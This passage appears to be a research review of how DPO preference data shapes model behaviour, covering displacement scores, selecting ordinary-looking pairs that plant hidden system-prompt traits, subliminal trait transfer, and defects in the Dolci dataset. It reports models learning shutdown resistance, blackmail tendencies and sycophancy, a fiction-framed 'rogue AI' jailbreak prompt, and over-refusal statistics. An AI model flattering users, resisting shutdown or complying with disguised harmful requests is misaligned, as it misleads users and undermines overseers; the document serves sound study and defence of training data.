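| Both responses refuse | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 13 − 10 = 3 | 0.75 |
| Chosen refuses, rejected complies | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 6 − 10 = −4 | −1 |
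| Same, with a longer rejected response | (3, 1) | (3, 9) | 18 − 10 = 8 | −1 |

The CHES score correctly identifies the first pair as the risky one, but the third row shows that a rejected response can raise the score just by being long. The length-normalized version fixes this by using average embeddings instead of sums. It equals minus the dot product of the chosen response's average embedding and the chosen-minus-rejected difference. Xiao and Aranguri's probe uses almost the same quantities, but it compares that difference with a behaviour instead of with the chosen response.

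The derivation assumes that training can adjust each embedding directly, and it replaces varying coefficients with 1. To check the score in real models, Razin and colleagues computed it for every pair in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their last embeddings, did not predict the fall.

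### Training to refuse that made models comply

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as the preferred one. If both responses were the same type, a reward model picked the better one.

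After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of these requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on such pairs moved probability from refusing to complying, as with "No" and "Never".

A forecast based on visible differences would probably have had the wrong sign. The data contains no pairs in which compliance is chosen over refusal, so the average chosen-minus-rejected difference for refusal should be positive. A developer would expect more refusals, whether they computed this difference or read the data.

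Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rate, while adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss only kept it from falling. The filter discards most of the data, though. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate dropped again. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following.

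Goodfire's R² of 0.9 on Dolci shows that visible differences between chosen and rejected responses can predict well what a model will learn from a whole dataset. Dolci may be a favourable case, because Ai2 deliberately made the chosen and rejected responses very different. Predictions from visible differences are more likely to be wrong when a developer trains an already well-behaved model on pairs of its own responses.

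### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another mechanism, the squeezing effect. Pushing down a response that is already unlikely mostly benefits whatever the model already considers most likely. At the level of single tokens, one step of size $\eta$ against a rejected token $j$ changes the score (logit) $z_i$ of each token by

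$$\Delta z_i=\eta\left(p_i-\mathbf 1\{i=j\}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the token's current probability. Every other token gains in proportion to its probability, so the most likely one gains most. With $\eta=1$ and starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a step against the last token gives about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token had almost nothing to lose, yet the most likely token gained 0.10, mainly from the two in the middle. If one of those was the chosen token, it became less likely, although in DPO the push towards the chosen response offsets some of this.

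Yin and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small coding models on 2,500 preference pairs. DPO made the chosen responses, the rejected responses and several variants of each less likely, while the model's most likely response became even more likely. They suggest this can help when the most likely response is better than the chosen one, for example because its code is more efficient. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen responses also become less likely on test data, so displacement isn't limited to the training pairs.

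The two mechanisms suggest different warning signs. CHES flags pairs whose responses are too similar, and a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies the same risk. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, instead attributes squeezing to "easy" rejected responses, to which the model already assigns low probability. Dolci's delta-learning pairs, whose rejected responses come from a very small model, might look safe when judged by similarity but risky when judged by the probability of the rejected response.

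Another limit of CHES is that it scores each pair separately, so it leaves out interactions between pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues found that after one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. After one step on a whole batch, however, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs, which cause an update for one response to affect others.

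The squeezing argument describes a single step, and its effect may not persist through a whole run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether each half of the DPO update, at earlier checkpoints, moved the model towards the final model's answers to held-out prompts. On prompts like those in the training data, the push towards chosen responses accounted for most of the movement towards those answers, and the push away from rejected ones had no clear effect in either direction. On prompts from another dataset, the push away from rejected responses moved the model away from the final answers early in training but towards them later, while the push towards chosen responses did the reverse.

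This is a problem for any forecast made only from the SFT checkpoint, because the gradients there may not predict how the model will later behave on unfamiliar prompts. Goodfire measured its R² on Dolci's own prompts, where this kind of reversal seems less likely.

### Selecting pairs with a hidden effect

Even when training does follow the preference labels, the text may not show what it teaches. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, select ordinary-looking preference pairs that together teach a model to behave as if it had a particular system prompt. Their method, logit-linear selection, scores each pair with a model called the teacher:

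$$w_i=\left[\log\pi(y_i^+\mid s,x_i)-\log\pi(y_i^-\mid s,x_i)\right]-\left[\log\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)-\log\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)\right]$$

where $s$ is a system prompt such as one that tells the model to love owls. The first bracket is the teacher's preference for the chosen response with that prompt, and the second is its preference without it. If the two log-probabilities are −38 and −51 with the prompt and −40 and −50 without it, the score is $13-10=3$. The researchers divide by the total number of tokens in both responses, discard negative scores and keep a fixed share of the highest ones.

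Apart from the factor $\beta$ and the length adjustment, this score is the DPO margin the teacher would have if it were given the system prompt. Behaving as if the prompt were present is therefore one way to reduce the loss on the selected pairs.

The theory assumes that log-probabilities are approximately linear:

$$\log\pi(y\mid s,x)\approx\psi(s)^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\psi(s)$ is a vector for the system prompt $s$, and $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector for the prompt and response. Training mainly changes the vector for the empty system prompt, and each selected pair moves it slightly towards $\psi(s)$. In their slides, Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest thinking of about 10,000 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a random pair vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.01 along the owl direction, positive or negative. If we select 10,000 pairs for which this component is positive,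 the components add up to about 80. In an unrelated direction, the components mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1.

Aden-Ali and colleagues applied the method to Tulu 2.5, an earlier Ai2 preference dataset. For each of ten animals, they removed every pair that mentioned it, cut the responses to 32 tokens and kept the pairs with the top 5% of positive scores, about 70,000 pairs. They then trained a model on these pairs with DPO and asked it about general topics such as budgeting or remote work. One model, asked about personal finances, compared unexpected bills to elephants lurking in the bushes. When Olmo 2 7B was both the teacher and the model in training, in many cases it mentioned the animal almost as often as it did when given the system prompt itself.

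Other subsets taught models to answer English questions in languages that the researchers had filtered out of the data. In a third experiment, they selected 28,361 pairs using a system prompt for an evil ruler. Larger models trained on these pairs gave evil answers about challenges to their authority about as often as with the system prompt itself, or more often. This is weaker evidence for a hidden effect because the researchers describe no filter for cruel or domineering text, so some of the selected pairs may have been visibly relevant. They also report the highest rate reached during training. On a question about building a hospital or a weapons plant, only one of the three models became clearly more evil.

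The effect was much weaker when the teacher and the trained model were different. Olmo 2 1B mentioned the target animal in 29.9% of answers when trained with itself as the teacher, and in 3.2% when trained with Qwen3 8B as the teacher. Developers who want to use these scores as a warning should therefore compute them with the SFT checkpoint they plan to train.

### What these scores add to a forecast

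Aden-Ali and colleagues built their subsets to produce an effect, and they leave detection to future work. A developer could use the same method for detection by writing a system prompt for a suspected behaviour and checking whether the scores tend to be positive across a dataset. The diffuse sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found in Dolci would be a good test. For each new behaviour, the developer would have to run the model on every response again with a different system prompt, whereas a probe can reuse saved activations.

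These scores can flag pairs whose text shows nothing wrong, but they don't describe the problem in words. A high CHES score means that the chosen response may become less likely, but it doesn't show what the model will say instead. Logit-linear selection tests only behaviours that someone has already described in a system prompt. Goodfire's concept scores can name an unexpected habit, but using them means assuming that the model will follow the visible difference between the responses, and the refusal experiment shows that it can do the opposite.

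*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method for getting a description from the data before training. SALVE keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a "soft prompt", a set of vectors used in place of a system prompt, that minimizes the DPO loss. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words and searches for the wording with the lowest loss.

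SALVE was tested on subsets of 25,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, selected to teach sycophancy or misalignment. Training on these subsets strengthened the intended trait in all five models. For almost all the models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which another language model could reliably guess the trait. On randomly selected pairs, SALVE's prompts were almost always generic.

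Individual results were less dependable. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, along with a remark about carbs, and another contained only a film recommendation. The researchers had also put one strong effect in each subset. A model learns many things at once from an ordinary preference dataset, and a short prompt may describe only the ones that reduce the loss most.

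## Forecasting what a whole dataset will teach

A developer choosing between datasets first wants to know whether training on one will cause a problem, and may not need a score for every preference pair to find out. Several methods from 2026 try to predict this for a whole dataset. Researchers tested most of them on supervised fine-tuning data, so applying them to preference pairs would require accounting for the rejected response, in a way that differs by method.

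### Simulating training with an average activation

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a task called Data2Behavior. Given a dataset and a model not yet fine-tuned on it, the task is to estimate how often the model will show an unintended behaviour after training. Their definition also covers each example's contribution to the risk, but they tested only forecasts for whole datasets.

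Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in data that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) had reported that a model can come to prefer owls by training on number sequences written by another model that prefers owls. The group similarly built datasets that make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People, keyword filters and language models had screened the examples for anything related to these targets.

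Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), has three steps:

1. Run the untrained model on the training examples, save the activation at the last token of each one, and average these at every layer.
2. Ask the untrained model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers.
3. Count how often the behaviour appears. This rate is the forecast.

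In symbols, the first two steps are

$$\mathbf s^{(l)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf a^{(l)}_i,\qquad \tilde{\mathbf a}^{(l)}=\mathbf a^{(l)}+\alpha\,\mathbf s^{(l)}$$

where $\mathbf a^{(l)}_i$ is the last-token activation for example $i$ at layer $l$, $\mathbf a^{(l)}$ is the activation during a test question, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If thousands of examples share a faint trace of pandas, the trace should survive in the average while their unrelated content evens out. The researchers found some support for this in 200 examples from each of two datasets. When they converted the activations into token predictions, "New York City" was more probable for the biased data than for ordinary data, though only at later positions in the text.

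The table shows how often each model named the target as its favourite.

| Model | Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Panda | 1.6% | 63.4% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | New York City | 15.2% | 17.4% | 38.6% |
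| Gemma 3 12B | Panda | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | New York City | 2.6% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

The forecasts had the right direction in six of the eight cases, while the keyword search and the GPT-4o reader flagged nothing. The forecast sizes were much less reliable. For Qwen3 14B, the forecasts for pandas and Reagan were almost the same, but training on the Reagan data made the model name him nearly every time.

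Side effects of fine-tuning partly explain the New York failure. Fine-tuning the same model on ordinary data also cut its preference for the city to 0.8%, so most of the fall came from fine-tuning in general. MDF adds a summary of the data to the activations, which apparently doesn't reproduce these side effects.

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3 14B would give unsafe answers after training on each of four datasets of instructions or code. The rate started at 40.75% and rose after training on each dataset, as predicted. But the forecasts were off by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change.

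The choice of $\alpha$ is a bigger problem. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported "the best result", but a developer could not choose $\alpha$ in the same way before training. For instructions that touched on safety, the forecast was 43.25% with $\alpha=1$, 47.25% with $\alpha=2$ (the reported figure) and 0.5% with $\alpha=3$, where the model's output had broken down. The true rate was 41.85%. Subtracting the average ($\alpha=-1$) gave 46%, a larger rise than adding it with $\alpha=1$, so some of the predicted increase may come simply from disturbing the activations. But adding a random vector lowered the rate, and subtracting the average for the instructions without safety topics barely changed it.

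A version for preference pairs could average the difference in activations between chosen and rejected responses, then add that average to the SFT checkpoint. The subtraction would help because a plain average also contains what ordinary text has in common. However, lessons in opposite directions would partly cancel in a single average, as with the probe scores for Olmo 2.

The published tests avoid this difficulty because every example in the bias datasets carried the same bias. Four Reagan examples gave a forecast of 15.6% with $\alpha=1$, and 256 examples gave 16.6%. Wang and colleagues expect mixtures of normal and biased data to be harder, and Dolci is a mixture of many sources.

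### Asking a language model to read the data

Goodfire objected to having a language model read the data because the model would have to guess what another model will learn. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such guesses are. The study needed many datasets with known side effects, and earlier research had produced only a few dozen. In one real case, Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest.

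The team chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed when a user is hostile, and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. It then searched for small datasets, of about 150 prompts and responses each, that would teach one of these behaviours while looking like ordinary training data. Two of its search methods were new:

- In data evolution, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets and then generates the data. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3 1.7B on each dataset and score the result. The descriptions that do best go into the next round, along with slightly altered copies.
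- In the other method, a language model learns by reinforcement learning to rewrite the responses in real training data. Its reward estimates how much each rewritten example pushes the small model towards the behaviour.

The team also used two existing techniques, including a version of logit-linear selection for supervised data. The four techniques together produced 9,119 candidate datasets. Claude Opus 4.8, which had played no part in the search, judged the trained models' answers again, and 6,575 datasets still raised the intended behaviour above its normal rate.

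The researchers then gave the data to language models and asked what training on it would do. In the multiple-choice version, three GPT-5.6 models each picked one of the eight behaviours. For 20% of the datasets, all three were wrong. In the open version, Claude Opus 4.8 listed four possible side effects, and for 19% of the datasets none of them matched the intended behaviour. Both tests are harder than predicting the effects of ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects a smaller language model could not detect.

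Machine-learning researchers also tried the task on 64 of the datasets. The 21 who passed an attention check made 168 predictions and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each.

| Scoring rule | Chance | Researchers | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset induced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Chance is 50% in the first row because many datasets induced several of the eight behaviours. The 86% is less impressive than it looks. When the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that a model trained on the dataset would resist shutdown. Always giving that answer would have been right for about 67% of the datasets, slightly more often than the researchers were. The 57% is better evidence that the forecasting model learned something from the text.

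Reading a dataset to audit it is therefore worthwhile, but it can't show that the dataset is free of problems. The researchers' accuracy was 24 points above chance on datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models had identified, but only 5 points above on those that all three had missed. A person and a language model reading the same data tend to miss the same things, so adding a human reader protects less than it might seem to. Larger language models weren't always better at the task.

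The multiple-choice test was also easier than a real audit because it listed eight possible behaviours. A developer has no such list and doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Some datasets did not produce the same side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, which limits how accurate any forecast could be.

For preference pairs, the language model would have to read both responses and describe what the chosen one tends to do differently. That might be easier than reading supervised data, because the rejected response provides a comparison. But it would be less reliable where training doesn't teach the visible difference, as in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. A fair test would need a similar collection of preference datasets whose effects researchers had measured after DPO.

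### Signals spread over many examples

Reading the data fails most clearly when no example shows the problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for the UK or Catholicism, to write short answers to ordinary instructions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target of the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, including models from a different family than the teacher.

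The researchers tested 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every answer, and none reliably stopped it. They also trained a classifier to tell clean answers from those written for each of four targets. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so each answer carried very little evidence of which group it came from, much like the single pairs behind Dolci's diffuse sycophancy.

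This can also happen when nobody intends it. Developers often train a model on another model's responses, a process called distillation, and one model generated nearly half of Dolci's chosen responses. In Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, negative emotion, political censorship and a tendency to blackmail passed from one model to another in this way. Filtering out the examples that obviously displayed a trait did not always prevent the trait from passing on. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* lists several possible reasons. One is that the model infers from the remaining data what kind of assistant produced it and adopts that assistant's other traits.

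In *GhostBusters*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the Phantom Transfer data to study how such traits spread. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the hidden trait without anyone naming it beforehand. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, GradDiff's labels for the UK, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin datasets were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, respectively. The labels from a rival method, ActDiff, were less clearly related to the datasets' subjects.

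A developer could use these labels to decide where to look, but couldn't tell from "British spelling" that the model will become fond of Britain. The test was also unusually easy, because each of the 4,000 poisoned responses had a clean counterpart and Gemma 3 12B was both the teacher and the model being trained. According to Barlark, the researchers call the task unrealistically favourable. Real datasets have no clean counterparts, but in preference data the rejected responses could perhaps provide the comparison.

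The same summary suggests that the signal isn't spread evenly. When the researchers used another of their methods to choose 1% of the poisoned responses and replaced them with their clean twins, the model mentioned the target 31% of the time, down from 63%. The rate fell only to 61% when the responses were chosen at random, and to 54% when a language model chose them. If that holds for other data, a small set of examples could cause much of a trait even though a reader would see nothing unusual in them.

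But the important examples may differ between models. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) changed which animal a model named as its favourite by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The training data was lists of random numbers, with no teacher model involved. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between random seeds for the same training recipe. A forecast made from the data alone could not predict an effect that depends on the seed.

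What a model learns from some examples also depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating in coding tasks, all with a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly the same as before training. When they mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt until the cheating examples made up 20% of the data, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%.

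They explain this with a simple regression model. When every example has both the task and the unusual prompt, the model can attribute the cheating to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the prompt rule that out, so the model learns to associate misbehaviour with the prompt. Averaging over the dataset would give the wrong forecast here, because adding clean examples lowers the average but strengthens the behaviour. Auditing each source separately would also miss the problem, which matters for preference mixtures that combine safety data, real chats and synthetic pairs.

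### Forecasting benchmark scores

Predicting how well a fine-tuned model will do on a standard test is much easier. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen come from the dataset and include its size, the length of its texts and the share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from a 100-step training trial and include how fast the loss falls and how much the gradients vary. A small statistical model trained on earlier runs predicts the test score from these numbers.

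The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B more than 1,300 times. On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the true score. These predictions are far more accurate than MDF's forecasts of behaviour, but the problem is also more limited. The developer knows in advance which test matters and can learn from hundreds of past runs what tends to raise or lower the score. The forecast could also miss a dataset that makes the model flatter its users without changing that score.

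The same approach could work for a behaviour already measured across many runs. The collection from Ye and colleagues would be a reasonable starting point, since it records how thousands of datasets changed eight behaviours. A version for DPO would need different inputs, such as the average difference in length between the two responses and how quickly the margin grows in the trial run. The approach still wouldn't help with a behaviour missing from the past measurements.

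### Training on a small sample first

A developer can train on part of the data, or train a smaller model, and observe the result instead of predicting it. The table compares this with the other methods.

| Method | Input | Needs model internals | Output | Finds responsible examples | Training tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDF | Dataset, untrained model, test questions | Yes | Rate of a named behaviour | No | Supervised |
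| Language model as reader | Text of the dataset | No | Description of likely side effects | No | Supervised |
| GradDiff | Poisoned and clean responses | Yes | Labels for a hidden trait | No, but other methods in the same study do | Supervised |
| TuneAhead | Dataset statistics, 100 training steps, past runs | Yes, losses and gradients | Benchmark score | No, but shows which properties of the data matter | Supervised |
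| Short trial run | Sample of the data, a model to train | No, only the ability to train it | Measured behaviour | No | Works for any kind, including DPO |

Prediction sometimes saves only a modest amount of GPU time. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, MDF took 449 seconds for the panda data on Qwen3 14B, and full training took 2,519 seconds. Training on a sixth of the data would have taken about as long as the forecast. Prediction saved more with Gemma 3 12B, taking 708 seconds against 7,371 for training. These were small runs that updated only a set of added weights, and prediction would save far more on a full DPO run with a large model.

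A sample can be enough if it keeps the proportions of the full dataset. In one experiment, Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of the hidden preference depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. With 40% poisoned, 5,000 examples had about the same effect as 10,000. But the sample should be drawn at random from the whole mixture, because Clarke and colleagues' result means testing each source alone could miss an effect of combining them.

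Training a small model first may also show what a dataset will teach another model. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on them, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The side effect appeared in all five for 72% of the datasets. That share was 84% for datasets whose effects the multiple-choice readers had all predicted and 53% for those they had all missed, so results from a small model transfer less reliably when reading the data fails to predict the effect.

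Those figures don't measure how many problems a trial run on a small model would miss, because the researchers kept only datasets that affected the small model. Some datasets may change only larger models. Phantom Transfer, for example, became more effective as the trained model got larger, so a trial run on a small model could underestimate it.

After a trial run, the developer still has to find out what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to reveal the subject. A broad preference dataset teaches many things at once, so its traces would probably be harder to separate. A developer could instead use the strongest forecasts from the SAE pipelines to decide which behaviours to measure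 in the trial model's responses. This would also test the forecasts before the full run.

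## Defects found in real preference datasets

Goodfire found most of the known defects in Dolci using two pipelines. The feature-conditioned pipeline found a general preference for heavy formatting and pairs that weaken safeguards. The prompt-conditioned pipeline found narrower habits, including invented links and a strange genre of fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues then compared models before and after DPO to see whether each habit had grown.

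### Weakened safeguards

In some parts of Dolci, the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. The prompts often disguise the request as fiction. In one pair that Goodfire quotes, the user describes an imaginary world called Cyberia where real-world ethics don't apply, casts the model as a rogue AI and tells it to find a dealer who can discreetly supply a certain substance. The chosen response goes along with the story and answers, while the rejected one declines. The trained model did the same on other prompts. When a user asked for help with a thriller in which a character has illegally made a handgun fully automatic, the model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

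Bhalla and colleagues measured the change with a safety score from 0 to 1, averaged over five public benchmarks, several of which include harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks. They also used a separate part of one benchmark to measure how often each model refused harmless requests, and tested general capability on 17 OLMES tasks. The last model in the table was trained on Tulu 3's preference pairs, and the others were trained on Dolci.

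| Model | Safety score, before → after DPO | Harmless requests refused | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.849 → 0.758 | 11.2% → 1.2% | 40.4% → 43.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.874 → 0.830 | 10.4% → 2.0% | 54.1% → 62.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.904 → 0.815 | 10.0% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 69.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.911 → 0.775 | 11.6% → 2.4% | 50.7% → 62.3% |

Before DPO, each model refused about one harmless request in ten. Afterwards it answered nearly all of them, which is a useful improvement. Whether that improvement justified the rise in harmful responses depends on the model. In Olmo 3 7B, needless refusals fell by 8.4 percentage points and harmful responses rose by only 1.2 points, which many developers would accept. In Tulu 3 70B, needless refusals fell by 9.2 points, but harmful responses rose by 12.3.

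One would expect both changes if DPO made the models more willing to answer in general but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The safety score may understate the loss of safety, because one of its benchmarks, XSTest, also gives credit for answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the models got better at that.

Ai2, which built both datasets, accepts the finding. In its September 2026 account, it writes that preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction or a hypothetical. It attributes only part of the change to pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Some of the rest could come from pairs unrelated to safety, if their chosen responses are consistently more forthcoming. The habit that Xiao and Aranguri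 traced in Olmo 2, where a word limit could make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, is a more specific version of the same problem.

### Invented links on sensitive topics

Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each of the four narrower habits and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO on Dolci.

| Habit | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
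| Links on sensitive topics | Total number of links that did not work | 37 | 412 |
| Praise in physics answers | Praise for the user's question, rated from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Pond fan fiction | Average of seven ratings for typical content | 3.26 | 3.87 |
| Benchmark recognition | Share of disguised benchmarks named correctly | 8% | 25% |

The result is clearest for links. The training prompts ask for resources on subjects such as stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in healthcare or the stigma of unemployment. In the healthcare example, the chosen response lists reports and university programmes with web addresses, while the rejected one names types of organization and a few advocacy groups without links. A text search for links in chosen responses matched 9,732 pairs, or 3.75% of Dolci.

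To count invented links, the researchers extracted every address from the model's answers and sent a request to each one. The check is imperfect because some working sites block automated requests and a working link can lead to an irrelevant page. But when the researchers inspected the links, almost all were invented. They report the number of broken links rather than the share because DPO mainly made the model give many more links. The share that were broken may not have risen, but the answers contained about 11 times as many broken links.

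Goodfire describes this as learning the appearance of helpfulness, or what looks helpful to a rater. That fits the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, since a judge that only reads the text can't tell whether a link works. But nearly half of Dolci had no rater. If Qwen3 32B gives more links than Qwen3 0.6B, those pairs would teach the same habit without a rater having favored links.

### Praise in answers about physics

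The physics pairs look fairly harmless. In the two that Bhalla and colleagues print, one user asks what happens when a sheet of paper separates the paths in a double-slit experiment, and another complains that nobody ever explains what a photon is. The chosen responses call the first user's confusion a sign of deep thinking and the second user's complaint "profoundly valid". The rejected responses are more neutral, but one describes itself as accurate and authoritative. A judge could reasonably have preferred the chosen response for its explanation rather than its praise.

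After training, the model also praised questions that didn't deserve it. The test prompts contained fake mathematical notation and meaningless equations, and GPT-5.5 rated how much each answer praised the question. The average rose by 0.86 points but stayed near the bottom of the scale, so most answers probably weren't effusive. Because the rating covers only praise, it would miss a model that accepted a nonsensical theory without complimenting it, which would be worse than praising the theory and then correcting it. The paper gives one example in which the trained model adopted a speculative theory's framing instead of correcting it, but doesn't report how often this happened.

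General sycophancy scores, by contrast, hardly changed. The 15 tasks behind the average include repeating a user's political views, giving feedback on work and judging whether the user was wrong in a personal dispute. Llama already scored high on these before DPO, which left less room for an increase. In one task, the model is asked "are you sure?" This task is the closest to the test by Blank and colleagues, but a 20-point increase on it alone would raise the average by only 1.3 points.

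### Fan fiction about a pond

Ai2 calls the oddest cluster "fart fishing". Its prompts ask for stories in which film or television characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish with the smell. In the pairs that Bhalla and colleagues print, the chosen response writes the scene in detail and the rejected one refuses in a single sentence. Few people would think to test for this cluster, which makes up about 0.3% of Dolci, or nearly 800 pairs.

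The printed prompts end with formatting instructions, such as including six placeholders in square brackets or putting the title in double angle brackets. Someone probably added these to existing requests to train models to follow instructions. A refusal can't satisfy them, which would give a judge another reason to prefer the story.

For the test, GPT-5.5 rated the model's stories for seven typical features, including sound effects and endings where friends drink a toast. Goodfire says the model responds enthusiastically to these requests after DPO, but its score of 3.26 before DPO suggests that it was already writing quite a lot of this material and that DPO strengthened the habit. The model had probably learned this in supervised fine-tuning, because the researchers found a much larger cluster of the same stories in that data. Ai2 also writes that preference training made Olmo more willing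 to produce these stories, although the published test used Llama.

### Naming benchmarks

Prompts in another cluster ask the model to recommend a dataset for a research idea from a list of descriptions. One describes a project on finding objects in images, and the right answer is COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both responses give that answer, but the rejected one is just the word "coco", while the chosen one explains the recommendation and repeats details such as the number of images. The pair seems to reward a fuller explanation, but it also trains the model to connect benchmarks with their descriptions.

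Bhalla and colleagues are concerned that a model that knows the details of a benchmark can't be evaluated reliably on it. How well their result supports this depends on what they tested, which the paper describes in two different ways. According to the main text, they showed the model a question based on an item from a dataset and asked which dataset it came from. According to the appendix, they showed it a description of a benchmark, written like a paper's abstract, with the name removed. The second version tests general knowledge about machine learning, and a model could do well on it without recognizing any test questions. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name, so the score could also have risen because the trained model writes longer answers and mentions more benchmarks.

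With 100 prompts, the increase from 8% to 25% is too large to be due to chance. But the researchers don't report whether the model behaved differently when it recognized a benchmark, or whether its scores were inflated.

### More formatting

Formatting is the most widespread of these changes and the easiest to check. Bhalla and colleagues searched the models' answers to OLMES questions for bold type, tables, emojis, horizontal lines and em dashes. They plotted the results relative to the rates before and after ordinary DPO, so the plot doesn't show how large the original increases were.

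The examples printed for the narrow habits show the same preference for bold type, even though the researchers picked them for other reasons. Seven of the eight chosen excerpts contain bold type, compared with three of the eight rejected ones. The sample is tiny, but its topics range from quantum physics to unemployment, so the preference could add up across a whole dataset.

### Labels that reward surface cues

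In many of these pairs, the chosen response has the unwanted property but is also better in some obvious way, such as being longer, better organized or more willing to answer. A different labelling method doesn't necessarily help. Ettinger and colleagues found that a fifth of Dolci's GPT-judged pairs had a chosen response at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, close to the figure for the pairs that no one judged.

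### Differences between the models that wrote the responses

To test where Dolci's diffuse sycophancy comes from, Blank and colleagues kept its delta-learning prompts and changed which models answered them. They used nine models from three families in 15 combinations, trained Olmo 3 7B on each resulting dataset, and compared its sycophancy with

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ is how often the model that wrote the chosen responses gives up a correct answer under pressure, and $s_R$ is the same rate for the model that wrote the rejected ones. The ratio predicted the trained model's sycophancy with an R² of 0.76. In Dolci's original combination, Qwen3 32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, which gives a value of about 3.1.

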